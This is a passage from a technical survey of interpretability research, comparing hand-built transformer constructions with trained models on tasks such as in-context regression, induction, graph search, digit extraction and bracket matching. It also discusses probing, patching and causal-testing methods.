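| 16 layers, noisy labels | Ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ² |

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the true weights. This penalty gives the lowest possible expected error, so the deep model was close to optimal. With fewer than eight examples of eight-dimensional inputs, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the smallest one.

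These comparisons can't identify the algorithm inside a deep model, because gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough reaches the same minimum-norm solution as direct least squares. Other evidence suggests that the trained models don't follow the ridge construction as written. They produced ridge-like predictions for eight-dimensional inputs with a width of only 16, too small to hold the 64 entries of the 8-by-8 matrix that the construction stores. With four-dimensional inputs, probes recovered Xᵀy starting around layer 7 and the estimated weights starting around layer 12, the order in which both constructions compute them. But nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, although the constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read.

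### From regression to sequence prediction

These models were trained on prompts already laid out as regression problems. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* extends the gradient-descent construction to models trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. In its simplest task, each observation s_{t+1} is a linear function of the one before it, with a different function for each sequence. Each pair of consecutive observations can then serve as a training example.

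In the constructed layer, each token has three blocks, for the current prediction Φ₀s_t, the observation s_t and the previous observation s_{t−1}. The two products, with blocks in that order, are:

| Product | Entries |
|---|---|
| Query-key | [0 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 I 0] |
| Value-output | [0 ηI −ηΦ₀; 0 0 0; 0 0 0] |

The query-key product compares the latest observation with the previous observation stored at each position. The value-output product subtracts the initial guess Φ₀'s prediction from the observation that followed, then adds η times this error to the model's prediction. An induction head makes the same comparison, but its softmax selects the best matches, while here every earlier pair contributes.

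A trained linear attention layer implemented this almost exactly when the researchers gave it tokens in the three-block format. In deeper linear models, they could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, and averaging this description with the trained weights barely changed the loss. However, they found the formula hard to interpret as an optimisation method, so even a compact match in weights didn't explain how the model worked.

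The researchers also tested full seven-layer transformers with softmax and ordinary tokens, replacing one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first made little difference. The replacement didn't work for the first layer, which copies the previous observation into each token and so builds the format the construction requires.

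That copying step explains why the error rose briefly before it fell when the researchers gave these models ordinary regression prompts, with x and y in alternating tokens. The first layer pairs every token with its predecessor, so it also pairs each y with the unrelated x that comes next. A prompt with n examples therefore also produces n − 1 false pairs. Ordinary least squares had a similar error curve when given the same false pairs.

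### The case against applying this to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the much stronger claim that this holds for any model pretrained on ordinary text and any well-defined task. They argue that the constructions support only the weaker claim, because the models trained in those studies were given only regression prompts. The sequence-prediction results partly answer this objection, since those models were trained to predict the next item, but their data was still synthetic.

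Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This comparison is weak evidence, because a change of basis can fill in the zeros without changing what a head does. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-J, another language model, whose weights kept changing during training while its in-context learning stayed about the same. Some of that change could also be between different weights that compute the same thing.

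Another objection is that the factor η/N in P ties the weights to a number of examples fixed in advance. Softmax attention avoids this problem because it divides by a total computed from the prompt. He and colleagues found that their softmax models worked on prompts longer than those used in training, while linear attention performed poorly.

A stronger argument against exact equivalence comes from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent. In-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order, which rules out exact equivalence. It doesn't rule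 out every related algorithm, because early examples can't use later ones under a causal mask, so stacking several constructed layers gives an algorithm that does depend on order.

In broader tests on LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning all or part of the model. The two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and the comparison varied with the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. In the regression construction, gradient descent acts on a small linear model held in the residual stream, so in-context learning could still work this way even if it isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the language model. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

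*Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis, but it also cites a 2022 finding that language models perform almost as well when the labels in their examples are random. A model would learn nothing useful from regression on random labels, so in those cases the examples probably help it recognise a task it already knows.

The training data can determine which of these two kinds of in-context learning a model develops. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes two-layer models trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set had fewer than about 94 processes, the models learned to identify which one had produced the sequence and used its memorised statistics. When it had more, they developed an induction head that also worked on new processes, although some later switched to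 memorising. The regression models saw a new function in every prompt, so they had nothing to memorise. Language models train on both repeated and new material, so the regression results don't settle which kind of learning they use.

### A trained induction model in four subspaces

Researchers can also fully read the weights of a small model that learns to copy. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the prompt lists items with their labels and ends by repeating one item, and the model must output that item's label. The researchers trained a standard transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward layers. It had 32 tokens and 32 positions.

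Without feed-forward layers, only four kinds of information can ever be in the residual stream, each in its own subspace:

| Subspace | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original token and position codes |
| 2 | Codes that the layer-1 head copied |
| 3 | Original codes that the layer-2 head copied |
| 4 | Codes that the layer-2 head copied from the layer-1 head's output |

Each subspace has one direction for every token and every position, or 64 in all. The researchers rewrote the query-key products and the output matrix in terms of these directions. The resulting tables are enough to calculate the model's attention and output for any input.

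One pattern stood out in each of the three tables: layer 1's attention to the previous position, layer 2's match with the copied token, and the output of the token found there. Together they make up the previous-token specification. The trained model had no comparable pointer pattern.

The three patterns account for only 95 of the tables' 28,672 entries. The rest are small, and the paper attributes some of this noise to the random starting weights and the randomness of training. The tables describe everything the model does, including behavior outside the specification, which covers only the part that solves the task.

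The paper also derives the patterns from the task's symmetry. It uses a disentangled version of the model, which starts with all weights at zero and trains on the average over all possible data. No item, label or position code is special, so rotating the data can't change the average gradient. This leaves only 19 numbers that training can change, however large the model is. In experiments, three of them grew large, one for each step of the induction algorithm. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly faster.

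When only these three can change, the output step develops first, because even a head that attends evenly to everything returns some of the right label. The layer-2 match develops next by improving on that output, and the layer-1 copy develops last. The total time for all three to develop grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs.

### Why trained matrices have extra entries

The regression and induction models had enough room to store different information in separate directions. In language models, many results share directions, and the overlap creates large weights that serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured these weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

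Their one-layer model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The direct path from the current token to the next is the product W_U W_E, a table with 16.8 million entries. The two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each entry separately, and improving one prediction changes many others.

For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", and the largest entry for "IN" in the table favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this entry, so the answer is still right, but the entry makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Turner and colleagues call an entry an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

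To find more of them, they expanded the whole model into direct connections between tokens, positions, outputs and 4,096 learned features that stand in for the feed-forward neurons. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. They estimated how much removing each connection would change the model's output probabilities. For samples of these connections, they also measured whether removal raised or lowered the loss.

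A connection's size poorly predicted its usefulness, as helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The connections with the greatest effect on the output, however, were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a training loss of roughly 3.3, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07.

A large entry that is missing from a specification therefore doesn't refute the specification, but researchers can't dismiss the entry as interference without removing it and measuring the effect on the output and the loss. Many of the extra entries in this model passed such a test. About 48 per cent of the sampled connections lowered the loss on average, most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit would take 2.4 per cent of the connections, or about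 eight million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would reduce this number, because a model can look dense in one set of directions and sparse in another.

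## Comparing attention and internal states, and testing whether they are used

A specification also predicts where each head attends and what each internal vector holds. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on graph search. Each prompt lists the one-way edges of a graph, names two candidate nodes and ends with a root node. The model has to name the only candidate that can be reached from the root by following edges.

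A model that reasons in text writes one token at a time, so it has to pick one node to explore at each step. Zhu and colleagues used Coconut, which feeds the model's final vector at the last position back in as the next input embedding instead of choosing a token. This vector can represent several nodes at once, so the model can explore them in parallel.

### A vector that holds every node reached so far

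The construction has two layers, and its residual stream has a content block, two buffers and a position block. Each edge is three tokens in the prompt: the source node, the target node and an end-of-edge marker. The prompt also has a reasoning marker just after the two candidates, and an answer marker follows the last fed-back vector.

Layer 1 only copies. It has five heads, and each one serves a single kind of marker:

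| Marker | Looks back | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 2 places | The edge's source, into buffer 1 |
| Edge | 1 place | The edge's target, into buffer 2 |
| Reasoning | 2 places | The first candidate |
| Reasoning | 1 place | The second candidate |
| Answer | 1 place | The last fed-back vector |

The heads find these places by rotating sine and cosine position codes. At every other token, a second term in the query-key product sends the head's attention to the start token.

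One head in layer 2 does the search. Its query is the content of the latest fed-back vector, and its keys are the sources in buffer 1. An edge therefore gets a high score if the search has already reached its source. The head copies the targets of those edges from buffer 2 into the content block, where the residual connection has kept the nodes reached earlier.

Softmax gives the nodes unequal weights and lets in a little of everything else. The feed-forward layer fixes this by setting every node's weight to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 if it is below. Normalisation then scales the vector to length 1. After c steps, the fed-back vector is

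t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ_{v in V_c} u_v

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the root, |V_c| is its size and u_v is the embedding of node v.

Suppose the edges are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d and x→y, the root is r, and the candidates are d and y. The search starts with r alone. After one step, the vector holds r, a and b with a weight of 0.58 each. After two steps, it holds r, a, b, c and d with 0.45 each, and y still has 0. The answer marker then combines this vector with the two candidates. Only d is both a candidate and in the vector, so it gets the highest score.

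The search needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer reasoning in text takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that reasoning in text needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof of the gap between the two approaches to future work.

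### What the trained model showed

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on graphs whose solutions take three or four steps. In stage i of training, the model produced i vectors and then had to predict the i-th node on the correct path. The trained model was almost always right. A two-layer model that reasoned in text solved about 75 per cent of the problems, and a 12-layer one solved 83 per cent. Guessing would solve 50 per cent.

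The attention patterns broadly agreed with the construction. In the layer-1 example that Zhu and colleagues show, the edge marker puts nearly all its attention on the edge's source and target. For layer 2, they added up the attention that each edge received across all heads and averaged it over the test set:

| Kind of edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
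| Source reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Source reached in the latest step | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The edges in the third and fourth rows are each a subset of those in the row above. The construction predicts the contrast between the first two rows, which is large at first but much smaller by step 4. It doesn't predict the differences among the last three rows, because it treats all reached nodes alike. By step 4, an edge on the correct path received almost eight times as much attention as the average edge with a reached source.

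The fed-back vectors had the same bias. Their inner products were higher with reached nodes than with unreached ones, higher still with the newest nodes, and highest with nodes on the correct path. A second model, trained with labels drawn at random from the newest nodes, was just as accurate and had a similar pattern, so the bias may not be due to the first model's labels, which always came from the correct path. The trained models seem to run the specified search, but with priorities that aren't in the specification.

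In a follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues asked why training on a single path per graph leads a model to keep several paths open. They assumed layer 1 already copies correctly and reduced the layer-2 match to one number, μ, which sets how strongly a reached node matches an edge that starts there. A new node's score grows with μ times the number of edges that lead to it from reached nodes. If μ were very large, the model would assign nearly all its probability to the node with the most such edges, even when the correct path didn't go through it.

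They prove that training keeps μ finite in such cases. μ rises while the correct next node has more of these incoming edges than the model's predictions have on average, and stops when the two are equal. If the loss rewards every reachable node instead, μ grows without limit. The proof uses linear attention, but a standard two-layer model behaved similarly. The gap in attention scores between the newest edges and the rest rose to about 60 and then levelled off. Once the model had trained on two steps, the same matching also worked for a third and fourth.

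This model's accuracy was 96.2 per cent. The final step varied more across random seeds and settings, because the answer marker didn't always get the candidates from the reasoning marker. The evidence is therefore stronger for the search in layer 2 than for the specified way of reading out the answer.

### A pattern can be present and unused

All these comparisons are observations. They show that the fed-back vectors hold the reached nodes, but the model might find its answer some other way. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the vectors from several trained models and measured accuracy again:

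| Model | With the vectors | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned for the task | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The two-layer model, the kind the construction describes, depends on its vectors, but the fine-tuned GPT-2 doesn't. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded GPT-2's vectors, the final answer was already dominant at the first step, so the model apparently solved the problem in one pass and then kept the answer through the later steps.

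Width also made a difference. The researchers trained models of different shapes, each with about 15 million parameters. Without its vectors, a two-layer model with 768 dimensions fell from 96.0 to 30.9 per cent, while a 12-layer model with 320 dimensions fell from 72.4 to 70.0 per cent.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, added a control without feedback. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 with Coconut and another with fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. In both models, the decoded probability of the right nodes rose from step to step, which earlier work had interpreted as a sign of search. Both solved the graph problems just as well without the extra positions, at 97.8 and 95.6 per cent. The pattern therefore isn't specific to feedback and doesn't explain these models' accuracy.

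The training method alone doesn't determine whether a model uses its vectors. Removing the vectors cut the Coconut model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

However, removing the vectors probably disrupted more than the search, because the two-layer model then scored 13.8 per cent, far below the 50 per cent it would get by choosing a candidate at random. A better test is to change the information in a vector without removing it.

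### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention replaces a model's internal state with the state from a run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a state recorded on the first sentence makes the model complete the second with "Paris", that state probably matters for recalling where the landmark is.

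A specification lets us predict the result of each swap. For example, in a graph with the edges r→a, a→c, s→b and b→d, and the candidates c and d, the answer is c from root r and d from root s. The first fed-back vector in the run from s holds s and b. If we swap it into the run from r, the next step in the construction adds d, so the answer changes to d. If a model works from the prompt without using its vectors, the answer stays c.

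Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model produces the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind the test, also called causal abstraction, as a foundation for describing a network by a simpler algorithm. The researcher still has to choose which state corresponds to which variable. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, testing the wrong correspondence can miss a structure that exists.

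Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping in internal states from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checking whether the model behaves as before. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, treats an explanation as a claim about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. In graph search, two prompts can have the same nodes within one step of the root but correct paths that go through different ones. The construction gives both prompts the same first vector, so if a trained model works the same way, exchanging its corresponding vectors should not change its behaviour. If the exchange made the trained model perform worse, that would suggest the model uses the extra weight on the correct path. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes applying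 the method to a small language model's induction behaviour and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

### A transformer that extracts one digit

Arithmetic provides a particularly clear test, because a textbook formula says what the intermediate results should be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to output one digit of a number N written in base B. D gives the digit's place, counting from 0 on the right. The formula is

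digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For example, 255 in base 7 is 513, so the digit at place 1 is 1. Three models with different random seeds averaged 99.8 per cent on combinations of numbers and bases that they hadn't trained on.

Darade and Thorat trained linear probes to predict each step of the formula from the models' internal vectors. The scores below are R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. The last column gives the score for predicting the same quantity directly from N, B and D:

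| Quantity | Value in the example | Best probe | From N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 7 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 36.43 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 36 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The digit | 1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The first three were easiest to decode in the early layers at the token for D, and the digit was easiest to decode in the last layers at an output position. This is a natural order for the textbook algorithm. The prompt gives N, then B, then D, so the token for D is the first position that can attend to all three numbers. The model could compute the quotient there, then use it to compute the remainder at the output positions.

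There was already reason for doubt, though, because probes could recover much of the same information from the networks before training, sometimes almost as well as afterwards.

To find out what the output positions read from the token for D, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values there with those from another prompt, in every layer. The other prompt differed in only one of the three numbers. If this route carries the rounded quotient, any of the three changes can alter the answer. In the example, the swaps would work out like this:

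| Change in the other prompt | Quotient it would pass on | Remainder after division by 7 | What the trained models did across the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| N from 255 to 300 | 42 | 0 | Kept the original answer every time |
| B from 7 to 8 | 31 | 3 | Kept the original answer every time |
| D from 1 to 2 | 5 | 5 | Gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time |

The output positions therefore use the token for D to determine which digit to produce, but they don't read the quotient from it, even though a probe can.

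The models pass on this information in their early layers. Darade and Thorat tested this by stopping the output positions from attending to the token for D. Accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent or higher when they did this in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 73 per cent when they did it only in the first two layers, 0 and 1, and to 32 per cent in all ten.

They also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task alone. The set they found had about a fifth of the candidate routes and still gave 93 per cent accuracy. N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the pattern was nearly the same for all three seeds.

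These results refute a specification in which the model computes the quotient at the token for D and sends it on. They don't refute the formula, because the model could still do the division at the output positions after N, B and D arrive. Darade and Thorat didn't work out what happens at those positions. A hypothesis that the model uses the formula somewhere would pass all these tests, so a specification has to include where each step takes place.

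### Replacing attention heads with Python programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads in language models with short Python programs and measured how much worse the models performed. Each program takes a sentence and returns a head's attention weights. A program might attend to the first token, the previous token or a related word.

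To find the programs, they recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and summarised the strongest weights in a prompt. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote candidate programs and revised the best one once, after seeing where it had failed. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four language models, and cost about $150.

Hayes and colleagues scored each program by the overlap between its attention weights and the head's. They compared the two weights for each pair of tokens, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

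Most heads were matched better by a program written for another head than by their own. Choosing the best program from the whole collection raised the average overlap from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. This makes the collection more useful, but a good score then partly reflects the search through many candidates.

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the heads' own attention weights, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so a lower value is better. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Accuracy on question-answering tests didn't fall significantly until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

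These figures are less impressive when compared with the results of switching the same heads off. In TinyLlama, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the question-answering tests, the two treatments gave nearly the same results for up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. Many of the best-matched heads attend mostly to the first token and may contribute little, so a program can replace them without explaining much.

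In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with the programs gave lower perplexity than switching heads off, whatever share of heads was replaced. Programs of the wrong type did far worse than either, raising perplexity more than tenfold by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced. At least some of the programs therefore capture attention that the models use.

Even a program that perfectly reproduces where a head attends would explain only part of the head, because the trained value-output product still determines what the head copies. The program also works directly from the text, whereas the head computes its scores from the residual stream. A specification would have to include which buffers the head reads and how earlier layers filled them.

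### When a swap activates a dormant path

Replacing a whole head or vector can change several things at once, so researchers often swap only one direction. If x_A and x_B are the vectors from two runs and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

Patching along a direction v copies the amount of v from run A into run B and leaves everything else unchanged. Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use v.

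Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units, which turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x). The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input, but the output doesn't use it, and the second can affect the output but is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch does this by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which is otherwise inactive. We would expect the same output from a direction that actually carries the input.

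Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences that mention Mary and John and stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model prefers "Mary", so they trained one direction in a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, each so that patching along it would shift the preference towards "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

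| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the query matrices of three heads that earlier work had identified as important for this task. The direction found there passes both checks. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers, so the success of a trained direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

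Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may partly lie in those directions. They add that the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

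The reply also applies the check to the three-unit network and concludes that it rejects even the third unit, which does carry the signal. Once the unreadable part of the direction is removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. But this is because the shortened direction was left at less than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, patching gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because a network with a single output can read only one direction. The check therefore doesn't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

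A specification reduces this risk if it fixes the direction or buffer before the test, because nobody then trains a direction to produce the desired output. Darade and Thorat avoided the problem by swapping everything that the output positions read from one token. The problem may affect one result from Aswal and colleagues. They found that amplifying certain directions in the fed-back vectors could steer their graph models, even though the models didn't need those vectors. On the graph problems, this worked only at high amplification, where a patch may well switch on a path that is normally dormant.

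## Trained models that solve the task another way

A trained model that doesn't match a specification may use another algorithm, or the same algorithm with its data stored differently. Balanced brackets are a good first example because researchers have a clear construction for the task, a proof about the alternatives and many trained models to compare.

### Finding the last open bracket

In a balanced string such as ([])(), every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. When a model predicts the next token, any opening bracket is usually valid, but at most one closing bracket is correct, such as ")" after "([]". An ordinary program keeps the open brackets on a stack, adding each new one to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears.

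Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, construct a two-layer transformer that finds the top of the stack. They assume a limit D on the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In layer 1, a head attends evenly to all positions so far. Each opening bracket contributes 1 and each closing bracket −1, so the average is the depth divided by the position. The feed-forward layer and normalisation remove the division and turn each depth d into a direction on a circle, at the angle

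θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

In layer 2, the score for position i attending to position j is

score(i, j) = 20D² cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

where θᵢ is the angle for the depth at position i, n is the length of the input, and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The cosine term favours positions at the current depth, the last term favours opening brackets among them, and j/n favours the latest of those. The start token counts as an opening bracket at depth 0. With D = 2, the last bracket of "([]" gives these scores:

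| Position | Token | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | 78.1 |
| 2 | ( | 1 | 82.5 |
| 3 | [ | 2 | 74.3 |
| 4 | ] | 1 | 81.0 |

The head uses hard attention, so it copies "(", and the feed-forward layer can then allow ")" as the next token.

Yao and colleagues also give a different hand-written construction, with D + 1 layers, that checks whether a whole string is balanced. Each layer compares every unmatched bracket with the nearest unmatched brackets on either side and cancels the pairs that match, working from the innermost pairs outwards.

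Some evidence suggested that trained models use the two-layer method. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported in 2020 that the second layer of a trained two-layer model often attends almost entirely to the last unmatched opening bracket, and Yao and colleagues offered their construction as an explanation. Yao and colleagues also trained models on strings of up to 700 tokens with eight types of bracket. Models whose position code was a single number kept separate from the token embedding stayed nearly perfect on strings up to twice as long. This shows that models can learn to solve the task, but the test compared only their outputs.

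### Why even uniform attention works

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked how much a two-layer bracket model can vary and still solve the task. They assumed that layer 1 supplies only each bracket's type and depth, as in the construction by Yao and colleagues, and worked out what layer 2 must do to be correct for inputs of every length.

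Their answer is a balance condition. Let A be layer 2's query-key product, let k_open and k_close be the layer-1 vectors of an opening bracket and its partner, and let q₁ and q₂ be the vectors of any two closing brackets that could end the input at a depth of at least 1. The condition is

(q₁ − q₂)ᵀ A (k_open − k_close) = 0

An opening bracket may score higher or lower than its partner, but the difference between their scores must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them.

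The proof starts with an input that leaves a bracket open, such as "([]", and inserts β copies of a matched pair before the final bracket, which doesn't change the right prediction. Each pair adds the same vector u to the head's output before normalisation, so the total is v + βu, where v comes from the original input. If u is not zero, a large enough β makes u dominate, and normalisation leaves only the direction of u. The model then has no record of which bracket was still open in the original input and can't predict the right closing bracket, so u must be zero in any model that predicts correctly.

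For u to be zero, the opening and closing brackets must contribute equal and opposite vectors. A bracket's contribution is the exponential of its score times the vector the value-output product maps it to. If the closing bracket's vector is twice as long as the opening bracket's, the opening bracket needs twice the attention, so its score must be 0.69 higher. This difference depends only on the lengths of the two vectors, so it must be the same whichever bracket is attending.

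Uniform attention satisfies the condition because every difference in scores is zero. It works if each closing bracket writes the exact negative of what its opening bracket writes. In "([]", the two square brackets cancel and only the contribution of "(" remains. In a longer input, several open brackets may remain, each with a direction for its type and depth, and the feed-forward layer picks out the one at the current depth. The attention weights in this model don't reveal the bracket structure, because the value-output product and the feed-forward layer together identify the open bracket.

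Wen and colleagues prove that such a model can handle strings of any length without a position code if it has a causal mask and a start token. Without the start token, "(" and "((" would give the same average, so the model couldn't distinguish depth 1 from depth 2. They also trained models with uniform attention, and these models were more than 99 per cent accurate.

Real models train on limited lengths and never reach the lowest possible loss. Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version of the result for such models, in which a matched pair may have a small effect that shrinks proportionally as the training length grows.

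### What trained bracket models learned

To see which solutions models learn in training, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer. The training strings had fewer than 28 tokens and two types of bracket, nested at most 4 deep. All the models predicted the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time, but most didn't have the stack-like attention pattern.

The patterns also differed between random seeds. Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 starting points and measured the average squared distance between the models' attention patterns on one test string. The distance was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When they fixed the layer-1 output to a one-hot code for type and depth, the distance fell to 0.24. Much of the difference between seeds therefore seems to come from variation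 in layer 1's output, although changing the form of the fixed code or the learning rate still produced different patterns.

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to have lower accuracy. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing the output when a block of matched brackets is added to the start of the input. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings, which is better evidence for the balance condition than the variety of patterns alone. The improvement also suggests that the models trained without the penalty had learned neither the stack-like construction nor a perfectly balanced alternative.

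An attention pattern can also be tidy but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy bracket strings. It was more than 96 per cent accurate, but one of its layers attended to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The model could copy each token by keeping it in the residual stream.

The "myopic" methods in the paper's title inspect single components, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix. Wen and colleagues prove that pruning a large enough random transformer can produce two models that share any chosen weight matrix but compute different functions. They say their results don't contradict work on whole circuits and don't rule out readable attention patterns. Researchers have since extracted readable programs from trained bracket models. A full specification goes beyond single components because it also fixes what each head copies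 and how later layers use the result. Testing it only by looking for the predicted attention pattern would still be myopic.

### Two ways to restore a shuffled list

Researchers know which solutions are possible in the bracket models but have not fully worked out the one that training found. Alur and colleagues could directly compare a construction to learned weights. They used the disentangled transformer, which keeps each head's output in a separate block, and they removed the causal mask.

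The input is a list of labels followed by a list of shuffled items. Each label gives the original position of the corresponding item. If the original list is a, b, c and the labels are 2, 3, 1, the six input rows are 2, 3, 1, b, c, a. The model has to recover a, b, c. It can do this by putting each item beside its label and then looking up the labels in order.

The proof and the trained model both do this, but they move the data in opposite directions:

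| | Written for the proof | Found by training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-1 query-key product | [0 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 I 0] | [0 0 0; 0 0 I; 0 0 0] |
| What layer 1 copies | Labels down to the items | Items up to the labels |
| Where the pairs end up | Rows 4 to 6, as b2, c3, a1 | Rows 1 to 3, as 2b, 3c, 1a |
| Where layer 2 finds label 1 | Row 6 | Row 3 |
| What layer 2 copies from there | The row's original item, a | The item that layer 1 put there, a |

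Each product is multiplied by a large number, and its blocks represent, in order, the contents of a row, the positions in the first half and the positions in the second half. Apart from small entries in the trained product, the two products are transposes of each other and share no non-zero entries. A researcher who compared the trained layer with the proof entry by entry would therefore find no match, even though both models pair labels with items and then look them up.

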